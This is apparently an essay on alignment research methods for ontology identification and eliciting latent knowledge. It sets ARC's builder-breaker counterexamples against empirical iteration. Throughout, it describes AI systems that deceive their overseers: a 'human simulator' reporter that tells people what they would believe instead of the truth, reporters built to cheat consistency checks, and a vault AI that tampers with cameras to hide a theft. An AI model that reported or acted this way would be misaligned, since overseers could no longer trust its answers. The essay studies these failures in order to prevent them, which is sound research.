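# Worst-Case Theory and Empirical Iteration as Ways to Research Ontology Identification

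## What ontology identification is, and what each research method asks of a solution

Ontology identification is the problem of finding the parts of an AI's model of the world that correspond to the concepts humans use. An ontology here is the set of things and variables that a person or an AI uses to model the world. Someone who thinks about a burglary has variables for the thief, the door and the jewel. A neural network that has learned to forecast security footage may have millions of internal quantities, none of them labeled and perhaps none that represents the jewel by itself. Anyone who wants the network to protect the jewel, or to answer questions about it, has to work out which of those quantities, if any, together represent it.

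Researchers disagree about how to study ontology identification. One school, based mainly at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, abandons a method as soon as someone describes a plausible situation in which it fails. Another tries methods on real models and revises the methods when they fail. Both schools are working on the same problem, which predates them.

### Diamonds, temperatures and ghosts

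Diamonds became the usual example because they look easy to define. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, describes an agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The agent measures its success by counting the carbon atoms that are covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. This goal avoids the vagueness of human values, but two difficulties remain. The programmers may not know what the universe ultimately consists of, in which case later physics may abandon the terms they used to define carbon. Or they may know exactly what diamond is but not know where the agent's model represents it.

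AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of an agent, illustrates the second difficulty. It predicts its sensory input by weighing all the computer programs that could have produced the input so far. Each program's output is a forecast of the bits from the webcam, but we don't know what anything else in the program means. One of the programs might well contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the world, but there is no general rule for getting from an arbitrary program to a number of diamonds. If we reward the agent for webcam pictures of diamonds instead, it can earn the reward without making diamonds, by building a device that takes over the webcam and plays such pictures.

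Forcing the agent to model the world in atoms doesn't make it pursue the intended goal. Suppose it considers only universes of classical atoms, so that a diamond-counting function runs directly on every hypothesis, and then experiments reveal quantum effects. The simplest explanation it can still consider is a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the result to the webcam. The agent would then plan to make diamonds in the imagined universe that contains the computer, and the function wouldn't count any diamonds it made from carbon in our universe.

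*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this kind of trouble an *ontological crisis*. It happens when an agent adopts a better model in which its old goal no longer has a clear meaning. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a set temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, but a quantum model may not refer to atoms at all. An agent that switched to such a model would have nothing to compute the temperature from.

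De Blanc also tried to adapt a utility function $U$, which scores the states of an old model $O_0$, so that it could score the states of a new model $O_1$. Given a map $\phi$ from each state of $O_1$ to a probability distribution over states of $O_0$, $U \circ \phi$ scores the new states. To choose $\phi$, de Blanc required that each model approximately reproduce the other's predictions when states are translated between them. For example, translating a state of $O_1$ into $O_0$, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give roughly what $O_1$ predicts directly. The two models should also agree about what the sensors will show.

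A simple search found such a map for a toy case. An agent believes its corridor has four positions and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five. The map matched each old end to the corresponding new end and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle ones, so the goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies.

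That paper concerns one agent that changes its own model, whereas *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) concerns the gap between a human's model and an AI's. Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables, which are quantities that a person infers using their model but never observes directly. For example, I can value the happiness of a stranger I will never meet, and I want the stranger to be happy, not just to look happy to me. But the stranger's happiness is a variable in my model, and such variables need not match anything outside it, as when people value the happiness of ghosts. So to help a human, an AI needs to know which functions of which variables in its own model, if any, correspond to the human's variables, and someone has to define "correspond". A *pointing method* is a training strategy meant to make an AI's answers or goals refer to the real thing rather than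 to how it appears.

Accurate prediction does not settle the correspondence by itself, because two agents can make identical predictions about the same observations while using quite different latent variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when one agent can be certain that its variable is a function of the other's, whatever the other's is. If the observations are split into two parts, the variable must explain all the dependence between the parts, and each part alone must be enough to determine it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, since any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it and the chunks are independent once it is known. Without further assumptions, these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, because the other agent could use either part of the observations as its own latent variable.

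De Blanc's example of temperature happens to meet the second condition. If the observations are camera footage, a fact that the footage hides fails that condition, and people worry most about facts of this kind.

### The SmartVault

ARC built its version of the problem around such a fact. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. Nobody can operate all the actuators by hand, so an AI does. The AI's core is the *predictor*, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge whether the forecasts look good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose forecasts that model scores highly.

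Many of those action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge them only by the forecast footage. Suppose the search finds a sequence in which a thief takes the diamond and a convincing fake ends up on the pedestal. The forecast shows a diamond in its place, people approve, and the system carries out the plan. More cameras would catch some of these plans. Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on that, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could fool all the cameras, and partly because an arms race between the owners and their own security system seems undesirable.

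The same plan also gives some reason for hope, because the predictor forecast the footage correctly, and it could hardly have done so unless something in its computation tracked the substitution the plan relies on. This is roughly what "the model knows" means in this literature. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but their working criteria include that some feature of the computation reliably varies with the fact, and that the model forecasts well because it does.

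So they add a second component, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked. The obvious way to train a reporter is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can see everything that happens and label the answers with confidence. They then hope that the reporter stays honest when a stronger AI takes over.

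### Two ways to fill in the human's variables

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the reporter learns to do. To simplify the question, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from "robber enters" to "diamond missing" means that the second depends on the first, and each variable has probabilities for its values given the variables that point to it. To reason with the net, you fix the variables you have observed and compute the probabilities of the others. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a real predictor to be this tidy. They use the assumption because a predictor could work like this at least some of the time, and because it lets them say precisely what an honest answer would be.

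The human's net has a variable such as "where the diamond is", with values like "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point. A *direct translator* is a reporter that computes each of the human's variables from the predictor's, so its answers are based on what the predictor has inferred about the world. In this example, it searches the points for the diamond and checks which of the human's values matches the diamond's location.

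A *human simulator* ignores nearly all of this. It uses the actions and the footage, including the forecast footage, to work out what a human who saw them would believe, and fills in the human's variables with those beliefs.

Here is how the two answer the question of whether the diamond is still in the vault:

| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
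| Nobody breaks in | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which can't be in the training data because the people who write the labels would get it wrong. More generally, let $z$ be everything the predictor has computed about a scene, and $v(z)$ the part of it that consists of actions and footage. The direct translator answers $t(z)$, and the human simulator answers $h(v(z))$, where $h$ is the human's reasoning from footage to answer. The training set contains only scenes in which the human's conclusion is correct and the predictor also has the facts right, so $t(z) = h(v(z))$ for every scene in it. Both reporters therefore get the same loss, the error score that training tries to reduce, and the labels don't favour either one.

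Human error makes the problem worse. If a labeller gets a scene wrong, the human simulator reproduces the mistake, and training penalizes the direct translator for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this aside, since it is enough of a problem that the two perform equally well in training when every label is correct.

De Blanc's map from new states to old ones looks vulnerable to the same confusion, and Christiano and colleagues think it is. An exchange in the comments on ARC's announcement of the report illustrates the problem for a later proposal that also matches states by their predicted observations. If someone wires the vault's camera and actuators to a box that simulates the human's own model, starting from an untouched vault, the camera will show what an untouched vault would have shown, whatever anyone does. A method that compares states by their observable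 consequences therefore puts the rewired vault at distance zero from the untouched one.

### How it relates to eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows, including facts that humans cannot check. Ontology identification is one part of ELK. Christiano and colleagues use the term only for the case where the predictor just runs inference in some probabilistic model, that model corresponds in some way to the human's, and the hard part is finding the correspondence. The other main difficulty they see is learned optimization, where the trained network itself contains something that learns or pursues goals. They describe the two more as "genres of counterexamples" than as separate problems, and in 2021 they could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

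The mismatch can arise without new physics. For example, an AI might forecast events from sociological principles that don't refer to what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues find the physical examples useful for thinking about the problem but not very likely, and they worry most about models whose workings don't resemble human abstractions at any level. Similarly, according to Arbital, an AI will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers that they are made of something new.

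ARC asks for less than earlier writers did in one respect, because it wants correct answers only where the right answer is unambiguous. Arbital also treats borderline cases as part of the problem, such as whether a diamond maximizer that has just learned about neutrons should count carbon-14 as carbon. For ARC, a thief swapping the diamond for a fake is a clear case, but replacing its atoms one at a time with fresh carbon over many years is not. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, explained in a comment on ARC's announcement that a robbery by incomprehensible technology still counts, because people can understand that the diamond is gone.

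Researchers have since applied the vocabulary of the vault example to language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "direct translator" and "human simulator" to describe the gap between what a chatbot internally represents and what its evaluators would infer from limited evidence.

### What each method asks for

ARC's worst-case standard comes from a research procedure called the builder-breaker game, in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker looks for a situation that defeats it. One plausible *counterexample*, however unlikely, is enough for a strategy to fail. In a counterexample, the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a question the model understands, and the model's latent knowledge contradicts that answer. Researchers make progress by finding a strategy that survives all known counterexamples, or a new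 counterexample that defeats a whole family of strategies.

A finished solution would be a strategy for which nobody can find a counterexample despite trying hard. The model with a reporter must also take about as much computation to train and run as the model without one, and do its original job about as well. A strategy that met these conditions would be ready for experiments. Christiano and colleagues would accept one other outcome, a test case that defeats every strategy they can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible at all.

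Empirical iteration has no single set of rules, so its standard is easier to infer from the results people report. Progress means beating earlier methods on tasks where the experimenters already know the answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's internal activations, which makes them fairly similar to the reporter. They count it as a success that these models matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tasks. Failure is a measured drop in performance, preferably one that suggests what to fix. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without three convenient features of the usual tests, and found that no technique for getting truthful answers from a model did reliably well on any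 of them.

Empirical iteration has a less clear endpoint than worst-case theory. The closest thing to a finished solution is a method that keeps working as models grow more capable and testers try to break it, though it could always fail on a later model.

The same result can succeed by one standard and fail by the other. In one task that Karvonen and colleagues used, a model had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Their method recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that reads a model's internals. This is a large empirical gain, but it fails the worst-case standard because the model was using the word to choose its hints and the reporter usually got it wrong.

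## The case for worst-case theory

Christiano and colleagues use this standard because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They want a strategy that works however large models become and whatever they learn. This goal is more ambitious than making today's models honest, but they suspect it is easier in some ways because researchers can look for failures on paper.

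### The rules of the game

A round of the builder-breaker game has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. For example, the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, but with different ones.
3. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that case. Here it would translate from the predictor's net to the human's.
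4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead, such as the human simulator.
5. The builder can dispute the story by asking for more detail, and then argue that the details contradict each other or that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the dispute, the breaker needs a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy, but can often revise the description of the good reporter first, perhaps borrowing an idea from the bad one.

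A test case only has to specify how the predictor works and how the people who label the data think, because those details determine what the reporter can learn. It can leave out nearly everything else about its imaginary world, such as who is president.

To win, the breaker has to show three things about the bad answer:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case someone might raise to clarify the words.
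- The answer is unambiguously wrong. This usually means that the question concerns something concrete that people easily understand, and that the situation isn't a borderline case.
- The model knows the answer is wrong. The best evidence is that the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while the reporter denies that the event happened.

The human simulator's answer about the fake diamond meets all three conditions, so the breaker wins. A predictor that can forecast how people talk about diamonds and rooms understands the question, the diamond is plainly gone, and the predictor had to infer the swap to predict the footage correctly.

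Both sides can start out vague. The builder may offer only a rough idea, such as "label only what you're sure of", and the breaker tries to defeat every strategy that uses it. If that is too hard, the builder fills in details, which makes the breaker's job easier. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal in the expectation that someone could formalize it. If a counterexample fails when they try to make it precise, they take that as a sign that they trusted their intuitions too far.

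One person can play both sides. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) is a blog post that describes the same approach to AI alignment in general. In it, Christiano says that his work mostly alternates between thinking of an algorithm and thinking of a story about how it fails. The post includes a dispute like those in step 5. In the story, an AI learns to simulate the world atom by atom, and forecasts its data by reading them off the simulated copy of the computer that stores them. This is impossible, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the AI could still reason about some things by rules of thumb and use a model that was merely lower-level than ours, or just alien, which would raise the original difficulty again. Christiano kept the repaired story as a counterexample.

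Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised roughly the question of how much doubt is enough to reject a story in the comments, and Christiano replied that a story counts as plausible until someone proves it implausible. Critics object that this standard admits very unrealistic stories. It does at least make the breaker's job quick, and the 2021 report gets through many rounds.

### Better training data

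Training on easy questions fails because the human simulator answers them as well as the direct translator does. The builder would naturally respond by looking for training examples where the two disagree.

One way to get them is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates the observer makes the same mistake, so it scores worse than the direct translator, which answers correctly.

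The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a far more diligent observer who would check all hundred weaknesses. This reporter does the best inference it can in the human's Bayes net. It still misses the tampering when the predictor fails to detect the weakness, but the direct translator misses it then too, so no example in the training data favours the direct translator. The reporter fails later, when the vault's AI finds an attack that relies on something absent from the human's net. For example, the AI might use a fact about transistors that no human knows to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless, and checking every weakness a human could think of wouldn't reveal this.

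If the gap lies in what humans understand, the builder can try to close it by teaching them. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean everything people do to improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. AI assistants could make this much faster, but they might themselves be dangerous. Debate and iterated amplification are proposals for preventing that by training assistants only on tasks that people can keep breaking down until a person can check each piece. The builder gets to assume, for the sake of argument, that these proposals work. An operator with that much help can plan and label tampering that no unaided human would think of, and a reporter that reasons with the original human net gets those cases wrong.

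This time the breaker argues that the method may need too much computation. The predictor got its knowledge by gradient descent, the standard training process that adjusts a network's parameters little by little to reduce its loss. We have no particular reason to expect science to acquire the same knowledge with the same effort. Training a model that can break down and explain why a given protein folds as it does could easily take far more computation than training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But a solution to ELK is allowed only a little more computation than the predictor alone, so the assistants might reach the limit before they had taught people everything the predictor knows. The bad reporter then reasons with the best net that humans could reach within that limit. As far as anyone can tell, it answers every training question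 correctly, but it misses any tampering that relies on the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

A builder could overturn this counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can, about as efficiently. Christiano and colleagues concede that such an argument may exist, but they couldn't see how to make it.

So the builder suggests letting gradient descent improve the human's net directly. *Imitative generalization* is a speculative proposal for doing this. Instead of searching for network parameters that predict the data well, it searches for a change to the human's own beliefs that would let the human predict the data well. Write $c$ for the change and $D$ for the data. The search looks for the $c$ that maximizes

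$$\log P(c) + \log P(D \mid c),$$

where $P(c)$ is how probable the human finds the change, and $P(D \mid c)$ is the probability that a human who had adopted it would give to the data. A trained model estimates the second term, since nobody can adopt millions of changes in turn to see what happens. If it all works, people get the best net that the budget can buy, whether or not science would have found it. Their labels would then expose a reporter that reasons only with what science could reach.

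The counterexample to this is an ontology mismatch. The net that predicts best may not contain the concepts "diamond" and "robber" at all, although the builder hopes that the search will leave them unchanged and only add knowledge about transistors. The net may also contain variables with the old names and new meanings, which is just as bad and perhaps worse, because people may not notice.

The formula shows why the search may not preserve the concepts. In an example from *My research methodology*, the best model works at the level of atoms and predicts the data directly. Adding a claim about which arrangements of atoms are diamonds doesn't improve the predictions, so $P(D \mid c)$ doesn't change, but it makes the whole package less probable, so $P(c)$ falls. The search therefore leaves the claim out, and the human gets excellent forecasts of the footage but can't tell how to label a question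 about the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues don't think this proves that ELK is impossible. They imagine that the aliens who simulate our universe have given us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that renders the result as video. Discovering the rules of the simulation might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but finding out which parts of the running program are us might take only a few, because the right answer could be obvious once we found it. This thought experiment would be enough for the builder if someone could explain how people would recognize the right correspondence in any model the breaker might propose. Nobody could, so the builder has a model that predicts well but no way to locate the diamond in it. Christiano and colleagues call ontology identification a crucial subproblem because it remains even if the breaker grants that every other part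 of these ambitious schemes works.

### Penalizing the wrong reporter

When the data can't separate two reporters, something about the reporters themselves has to. The builder can add a *regularizer*, which is a penalty for some property other than wrong answers, so that training minimizes

$$L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda R,$$

where $L_{\text{answers}}$ measures the errors, $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength. If the labels contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same $L_{\text{answers}}$, and training favours whichever has the lower $R$. The builder wants a penalty that is always lower for the direct translator. From here on, "human simulator" also covers the improved versions that reason with the best net humans could come to understand.

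Penalizing complexity looks promising because a human simulator has to contain the whole human model, including how all the concepts relate to each other, while the direct translator only needs a way to find each concept in the predictor. The builder can widen this difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, since the human simulator needs most of the human model even for that.

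Penalizing complexity stops working when the predictor is very large. The human simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, but the direct translator's depends on how much the predictor's model differs from the human one, and that difference has no obvious upper limit. Christiano and colleagues give a precise example in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor models every cell. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain those totals with objects, such as one that moves diagonally and another that flickers. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human simulator only has to store how the objects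 behave, which grows more slowly. If the objects are big enough, the human simulator is simpler.

**Computation time.** The human simulator has to run inference through the human's entire net to answer even one question. The direct translator can look the answer up, so perhaps the builder should penalize slowness instead of length. A big predictor causes trouble here too, because if it has $10^{13}$ nodes, a reporter that does only a little computation on each one is still slow.

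That would be decisive if the human simulator did a fixed amount of work, but it tries its best at inference, which may take more effort the more questions it has to get right. The direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, and this advantage might increase as the predictor grows. The breaker therefore has to claim that the inference problems in the training data are fairly easy. Some inference problems are hopelessly hard, such as working out a message from its encrypted form, but the direct translator may not solve those either, in which case they don't help the builder.

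Christiano and colleagues admit that this counterexample is weaker than the ones before it. Someone might construct a dataset full of problems that are a lot of work for the human simulator but little for a reporter that knows what really happened. They couldn't rule this out and left it for further research.

**Dependence on downstream variables.** The predictor computes the forecast footage last, so it seems suspicious for a reporter to rely on it. An honest reporter should use what the predictor computed about the diamond along the way. The builder can penalize the reporter for all the computation that went into the values it reads, plus the computation it does itself. Without the second penalty, a reporter could avoid the first by reading only the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's computation.

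This makes the human simulator need a lot of compute even if human inference is easy, because the compute needed to run the predictor for longer doesn't depend on the human's net. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long afterwards. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has reached the theft. The human simulator needs the predictor to run until the rip, because that is what would change the human's mind.

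The breaker reverses the order of events by having a careful robber tamper with the camera first, so that it will show the diamond forever, and take the diamond only if nobody can find out. When the robber tampers with the camera, it's still uncertain whether the diamond will be taken, but it's already certain that the human will believe it's there. A reporter could say the diamond is safe as soon as it finds an argument that *either* the diamond is safe *or* the human will believe it is. This reporter can stop earlier than the direct translator, so it uses less computation. If the shortcut ever saves time on the training data, training may produce this reporter.

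The direct translator depends on details of one particular predictor. It might check for a diamond by testing whether the 38th node equals the 187th, and rearranging the nodes would make its answers meaningless. A human simulator only needs to find the actions and the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. The builder can therefore penalize a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

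This answers the counterexample about complexity, although it sounds like a hack. If you know how human concepts map onto a predictor, you know a lot about the predictor. The direct translator's parameters can therefore help describe the predictor as well as translate. The predictor and direct translator together might then take fewer parameters to describe than the predictor and human simulator together, even when the direct translator alone takes more than the human simulator alone.

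The breaker's reporter stores a description of the predictor. Before each question, it checks a random part of the predictor against this description. It outputs nonsense if anything doesn't match, and otherwise acts as a human simulator. It gets the best possible score because it works with exactly one predictor, and the check takes almost no time. Storing the description takes extra parameters, but not many if the predictor is simple to describe. Even an enormous predictor can be simple to describe. For example, a model of atoms applies the same short laws to every atom. Such a predictor also gets around the penalties on complexity and computation time, because its size makes the direct translator long and slow.

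A good predictor also needs information about the initial state of the world, including what people are like, and no short description covers that. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the strategy work, but they don't consider the question completely settled.

A human simulator treats each scene separately and gives the answers a human would find most convincing, so the builder can try to detect one by comparing its answers across scenes. If two scenes are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a human could spot it, that inconsistency suggests the reporter is a human simulator.

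Some signs are subtler. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault prevents it, and some of the vault's plans share a harmless-looking feature, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. The predictor has learned that this feature helps to corrupt the camera. When the feature is present, the predictor assigns a probability of 49% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence of the diamond, so it predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. The human doesn't know what the feature does and assigns 1% to each outcome.

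The human simulator uses the forecast that the diamond will look safe half the time and explains it as the human would, treating tampering and defence as equally likely. It therefore reports each about 25% of the time. It hardly ever reports both, because either one is enough to explain why the diamond looks safe.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond defended | Both together | Both, if they were independent |
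|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | about 6% |

The example is simplified, since the vault might not have the resources to do both. But whatever the true relationship between the two events, the human simulator makes them look more opposed than the direct translator does, and the builder can penalize it for that.

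To avoid the penalty, a bad reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across exponentially many other scenes that it can't see. In a related result from complexity theory, a weak verifier can check far more by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one, because separated provers find it very hard to coordinate a lie. The builder hopes that honesty would then take the reporter the least computation. Even the reporter that memorized its predictor would have to do more than simulate a human one scene at a time.

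The breaker sketches a reporter that cheats. It starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that would expose it, and adjusts the answers to counteract them while leaving the forecast footage alone. To do this, it must know where the human's expectations go wrong, which seems to require running the huge predictor repeatedly. But a model only slightly better than the human's might be enough. If the human's net has $N$ nodes and the predictor's has $10^{12}N$, the reporter could find many of the human's mistakes by using a net with $2N$ nodes, with almost no extra computation.

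This is the other counterexample that Christiano and colleagues call weak. They say the argument is very far from watertight, and some consistency check may well give the direct translator a large advantage. The builder's side is also unfinished, because nobody has explained in general how to write a check that tolerates ordinary human errors and still catches anything.

At first they thought the hard part was finding any penalty that favoured the direct translator. By the end of these rounds, they had several that seemed to deal with the simplest version of the human simulator, and they were no longer sure whether a fundamental difficulty remained or only many technical ones.

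They also had some vaguer ideas without clear counterexamples. One builds on the reporter that stops early. That reporter searches for arguments that the diamond is really safe, so it must contain some information about direct translation, and separating its shortcuts from the rest might leave a direct translator. Another is to specify only a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and rely on the consistency requirement to determine the rest. They most liked the idea of examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's model is, while the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that fits. They couldn't yet say what a "reason" was in this sense. Christiano continued the game after the report, in a post for the Alignment Research Center that restates proposals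 by four other researchers and gives one or two counterexamples to each.

### Why do this on paper?

The main practical argument for worst-case theory is that it lets researchers test strategies quickly. The rounds above cover nine kinds of strategy, and nobody had to train a network. It's often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves, and Christiano and colleagues think they can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one.

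Simple cases are enough for worst-case theory, because a strategy that has to work for every plausible predictor has to work for one that uses a Bayes net. Researchers can therefore spend their time on examples they fully understand. Christiano and colleagues would find it odd if a method worked on messy predictors and failed on neat ones. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says he hasn't seen any alignment scheme that relies on a model's complexity to work. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have *some* part with a convenient property, such as a neuron whose behaviour is easy to understand, but less likely to have that property in every part. The 2021 report also mentions other simple test cases, and similar counterexamples applied to all of them.

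I think this is a better reason to take the failures seriously than to give up on the strategies that failed. Real networks may have some regularity that a strategy could exploit and that no invented example includes. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this drawback of its approach and accepts it so that it can consider many ideas quickly.

Requiring a solution to work in the worst case also narrows the search. Most proposals quickly fail on some counterexample, and each counterexample shows what the next proposal has to handle. If a worst-case solution exists, this should lead towards it faster than trying everything that might work in practice. But such a solution may not exist, so the approach is a gamble.

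Some failures are also hard to produce in a laboratory. Researchers can detect a human simulator only when the model has information that people can't check, and in 2021 models were mostly too weak for a good test. Theoretical work can start before such experiments are practical. Christiano and colleagues worried that the answers might become urgent soon after the experiments became straightforward.

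"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" reports that many machine learning researchers object to theoretical work on alignment because it lacks feedback, so nobody finds out when it has gone wrong. The paper largely agrees, and offers its game of strategies and counterexamples as the remedy. The game uses only strategies and counterexamples that the paper considers possible to make precise, so there is rarely a need to argue about whether a strategy "really" solves the problem. In the paper's view, the game provides the feedback that proof provides in mathematics and experiment provides in an empirical science.

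Cryptography offers some precedent. According to *My research methodology*, early cryptographers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. A commenter on the post pointed to another precedent in distributed computing theory, where Nancy Lynch advises people trying to prove a task impossible to also keep trying to do it, in case it is possible. Christiano concedes that theorists in ordinary algorithms research have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case, because they can write down a whole graph but nobody can write down a whole world.

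Wei Dai, who also commented on the post, thought the comparison with cryptography should make Christiano more pessimistic, since systems with security proofs have turned out to have holes. Christiano answered that people who look for attacks outside a proof's assumptions usually find them easily, and that most such holes survive because nobody made security a priority. This answer helps his case only if AI developers are more careful than the people who build secure software. Christiano was less sure that alignment resembles security in the first place.

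Failed strategies can still be useful, because they show experimenters what to measure and can be combined. If Christiano and colleagues had to cope with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training but fails later has most likely been imitating humans, so when reporters disagree, an alarming answer that no human would have given deserves attention. This would stop working if training rewarded the reporters for being alarming or for differing from each other.

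Christiano still sees a need for experiments. In *My research methodology*, he expects no proof of safety. He hopes at best for a set of convincing arguments, together with some years in which people have tried and failed to think of a plausible way for the method to go wrong. Experiments could still turn up a failure nobody had imagined, and they would have to supply numbers that theory can't. An argument might show that an aligned system needs only a bounded amount more resources than an unaligned one, but it matters a great deal whether it needs 1.01 times as much or 101 times. Then someone has to write the code, collect the data and deal with the ways real training differs from the version on paper. He expects this applied work to take orders of magnitude more effort than the theory, even if the theory goes very well.

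Christiano wants theoretical and empirical work to go on at the same time. Teams need practice at making alignment techniques work on real systems. Experiments may also reveal something that changes how everyone thinks about the problem, and it's better to learn that early. And he thought there was a good chance, perhaps 50%, that theory would produce no big insights and only empirical work would matter. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he still argues for an ambitious theoretical project, but writes that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding. He now thinks it should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a bit of effort reserved for the most promising new methods.

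## The case for empirical iteration

Researchers who favour empirical iteration accept that a human simulator can fit the training data as well as a direct translator. But they doubt that real training would produce a human simulator, and they suspect that people could fix the problem if it did. Both views concern what networks actually learn, so these researchers would rather test them by training networks.

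### Two hopes

Christiano and colleagues write that people who expect alignment to work out in practice seem to hold one of two hopes.

One hope is that ELK will be easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent AIs. A reporter trained on questions that people can answer with confidence may also answer harder ones honestly. If it doesn't, another practical method may work, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute. The ontology mismatch would then never come up. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to understand a scene to forecast the footage, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer a question.

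The other hope is that ELK will be hard to solve in superintelligent AIs, but that nobody needs to train those yet. Developers could train only weaker AIs, using methods such as debate, and these could then help us reach a safer position, perhaps by solving alignment themselves. Christiano and colleagues hadn't spoken to anyone who both expected ELK to be a real problem in practice and was comfortable leaving it unsolved.

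Most of the industry already takes a similar approach. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people work on what it calls iterative alignment, adjusting trained models by optimizing their output. It also lists the assumptions behind this work, including that progress is generally smooth and that models learn a "fundamentally humanish ontology". If models do learn such an ontology, ontology identification is a much smaller problem than ARC fears.

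### Reasoning without data

Some advocates of iteration also think that theory alone isn't enough. Each step of an informal argument might be wrong, and the risk of error grows with each step. If every step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 20-step argument has only about a 36% chance of being right. A long enough argument is no better than a guess unless someone checks it against data along the way.

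On this view, scientists have hardly ever solved a major problem without experimenting on the thing itself. The apparent exceptions rely on theories that had already passed many tests. For example, physicists can reason about whether black holes destroy information without experimenting on one, because they have tested general relativity thoroughly elsewhere. Alignment researchers have no comparably well-tested theory.

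This argument is weaker against a single counterexample, which usually takes only a few steps to state, than against the claim that a strategy must be safe because clever people have failed to find a counterexample.

### How the loop works for a reporter

Applied to a reporter, empirical iteration has four steps:

1. Train the reporter on cases that people can check.
2. Test it on harder cases where the experimenter knows the truth but the training signal doesn't contain it.
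3. Find out what the reporter has learned when it gets these wrong.
4. Change the data, the training objective or the part of the model that the reporter reads, and start again.

The second step is difficult because nobody can grade answers to questions that experts can't answer. Experimenters therefore use questions with known answers, but train the reporter only on the easy ones, or only on labels from people who know less than the model. They keep the true answers for scoring.

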